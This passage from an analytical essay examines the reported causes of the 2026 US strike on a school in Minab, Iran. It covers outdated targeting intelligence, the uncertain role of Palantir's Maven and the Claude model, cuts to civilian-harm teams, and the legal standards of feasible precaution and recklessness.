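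Good evidence indicates that outdated intelligence contributed. American officials have said so, and anyone who buys the images can compare them with the classification. The school was also probably the intended target, rather than being hit by a stray shot at the neighbouring base. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, but the objections quoted in the article concern the Council's record and alleged bias, not the evidence about the building.

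The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials used images about seven years old in which the school did not appear. This is hard to reconcile with the football pitch, which already existed in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the images were older than that, or they showed the pitch and nobody recognised what it meant. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* gives a different account of the intelligence, in which the United States believed that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify this adequately. Planners could have held both mistaken beliefs, since a commander could plausibly be inside a building they took for part of a naval base, but no public evidence settles the matter.

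The role of AI is much less certain. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed people for overlooking clear signs of a school, according to a Semafor report relayed in Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). In September, the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

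These accounts can be partly reconciled, since people left the wrong classification in the database and also wrongly assumed that software would catch it. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report that is harder to reconcile with the claim about that assumption. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency". If those warnings appeared in Maven, the software did roughly what staff reportedly expected. If they appeared in a different program, as they may have, both the CNN report and the claim about the assumption could be true.

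It is also unknown whether an AI model moved the site up the list, or whether image-recognition software ever examined the building. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, the language model then used with Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the strike by itself. Without AI, a planner working from the same entry could have chosen the same building. But Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, which probably gave people fewer chances to open the file and question it.

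The Pentagon could answer several of these questions. According to Egypt Independent, investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, and a Central Command official attributed the later delay to needing to examine failures that went back years. By October the report was nearly complete, but advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times. Both houses of Congress were considering bills to force its release.

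### Who vouched for the data

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all traditionally take part in approving a target. Based on the public evidence, none of them vouched that the Minab entry was still correct in February 2026.

| Who | What they could vouch for | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who noticed changes in 2019 | The site no longer looked the same | The note never reached the main database |
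| Staff who kept the database | The site had once been military | A recent check |
| Palantir | How its software combined the data | By its own account, responsibility for errors in the data |
| Central Command's targeting staff | The site's place in the plan of attack | Their own check of the old entry |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Who used the buildings nearby | A request to review the site |

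The people known to have noticed the changes were far removed from the decision, and those close to it seem to have assumed the entry was correct. Several such approvals give little assurance, because they all depend on the same database entry. According to The New York Times, one possible reason nobody corrected the entry is that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles, before the navy became a priority of the war.

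Hegseth had cut civilian-harm teams across the Pentagon by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Review by such a team had become routine, though it was never mandatory. Officials who spoke to Allam thought the abolished programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the preceding year. It is less clear whether it would have saved this school, since the specialists might have started from the same database. But they would have been the only people on the list whose job was to look for civilians.

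An entry becomes less reliable every year, even if it was right at first. Suppose that one military site in 200 turns to civilian use each year. On a list of 1,000 targets that nobody has checked for seven years, about 34 would now be civilian. If someone had checked every entry within the past year, there would be at most five. A better model would not lower the figure of 34 if it used only the same entries. The most useful information a display could add to a target's classification is therefore who last confirmed it and when.

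Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies, but this is a single anonymous source, and there is no figure for the anomalies it missed. If the feature works even moderately well, a commander would now struggle to argue that running it before a planned strike was not feasible. The feature also creates a new risk, because staff who wrongly expected Maven to find stale data in February now have a better reason to rely on it to do so.

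### Lawful reliance and well-grounded reliance

The fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that it had acted recklessly, knowing of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The evidence for that failure is strong, because a recent photograph would have been enough to raise doubt and the United States had years to take one.

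Recklessness is a more serious finding and depends on what particular people knew, which makes CNN's account important. If officers saw a warning that the intelligence was old and dismissed it to save time, they knew of the risk. If they believed the software would have warned them, they may only have been careless. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for attacks on civilians, but many read the statute of the International Criminal Court as requiring more.

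An officer can therefore act lawfully on grounds that were unsound from the start. In 1999, for example, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had been trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed their mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor found that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought charging senior leaders would be inappropriate, because another agency had given them wrong information.

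That seems fair to the aircrew, who had no means of checking. But if every official can blame wrong information from somebody else, perhaps no one will answer for the mistake. The committee partly anticipated this by saying that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. Orenstein (2026) similarly argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict demands learning from Minab and reforming to prevent the next failure. An officer who approved the site from a symbol on a map might have a defence under the Rendulic standard, but the people who decided how old an entry could be before it had to be rechecked would have a weaker one.

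Good grounds for believing a system's output don't guarantee that an attack is lawful, either. Suppose a detector that has been right 99 times in 100 on similar command posts in the same terrain flags another one. A drone overhead could confirm the identification in five minutes, and the command post is not about to move, but the operator recommends an immediate strike. Even if the target turns out to be real, and the operator's belief was therefore both well grounded and correct, the attack fell short of the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.
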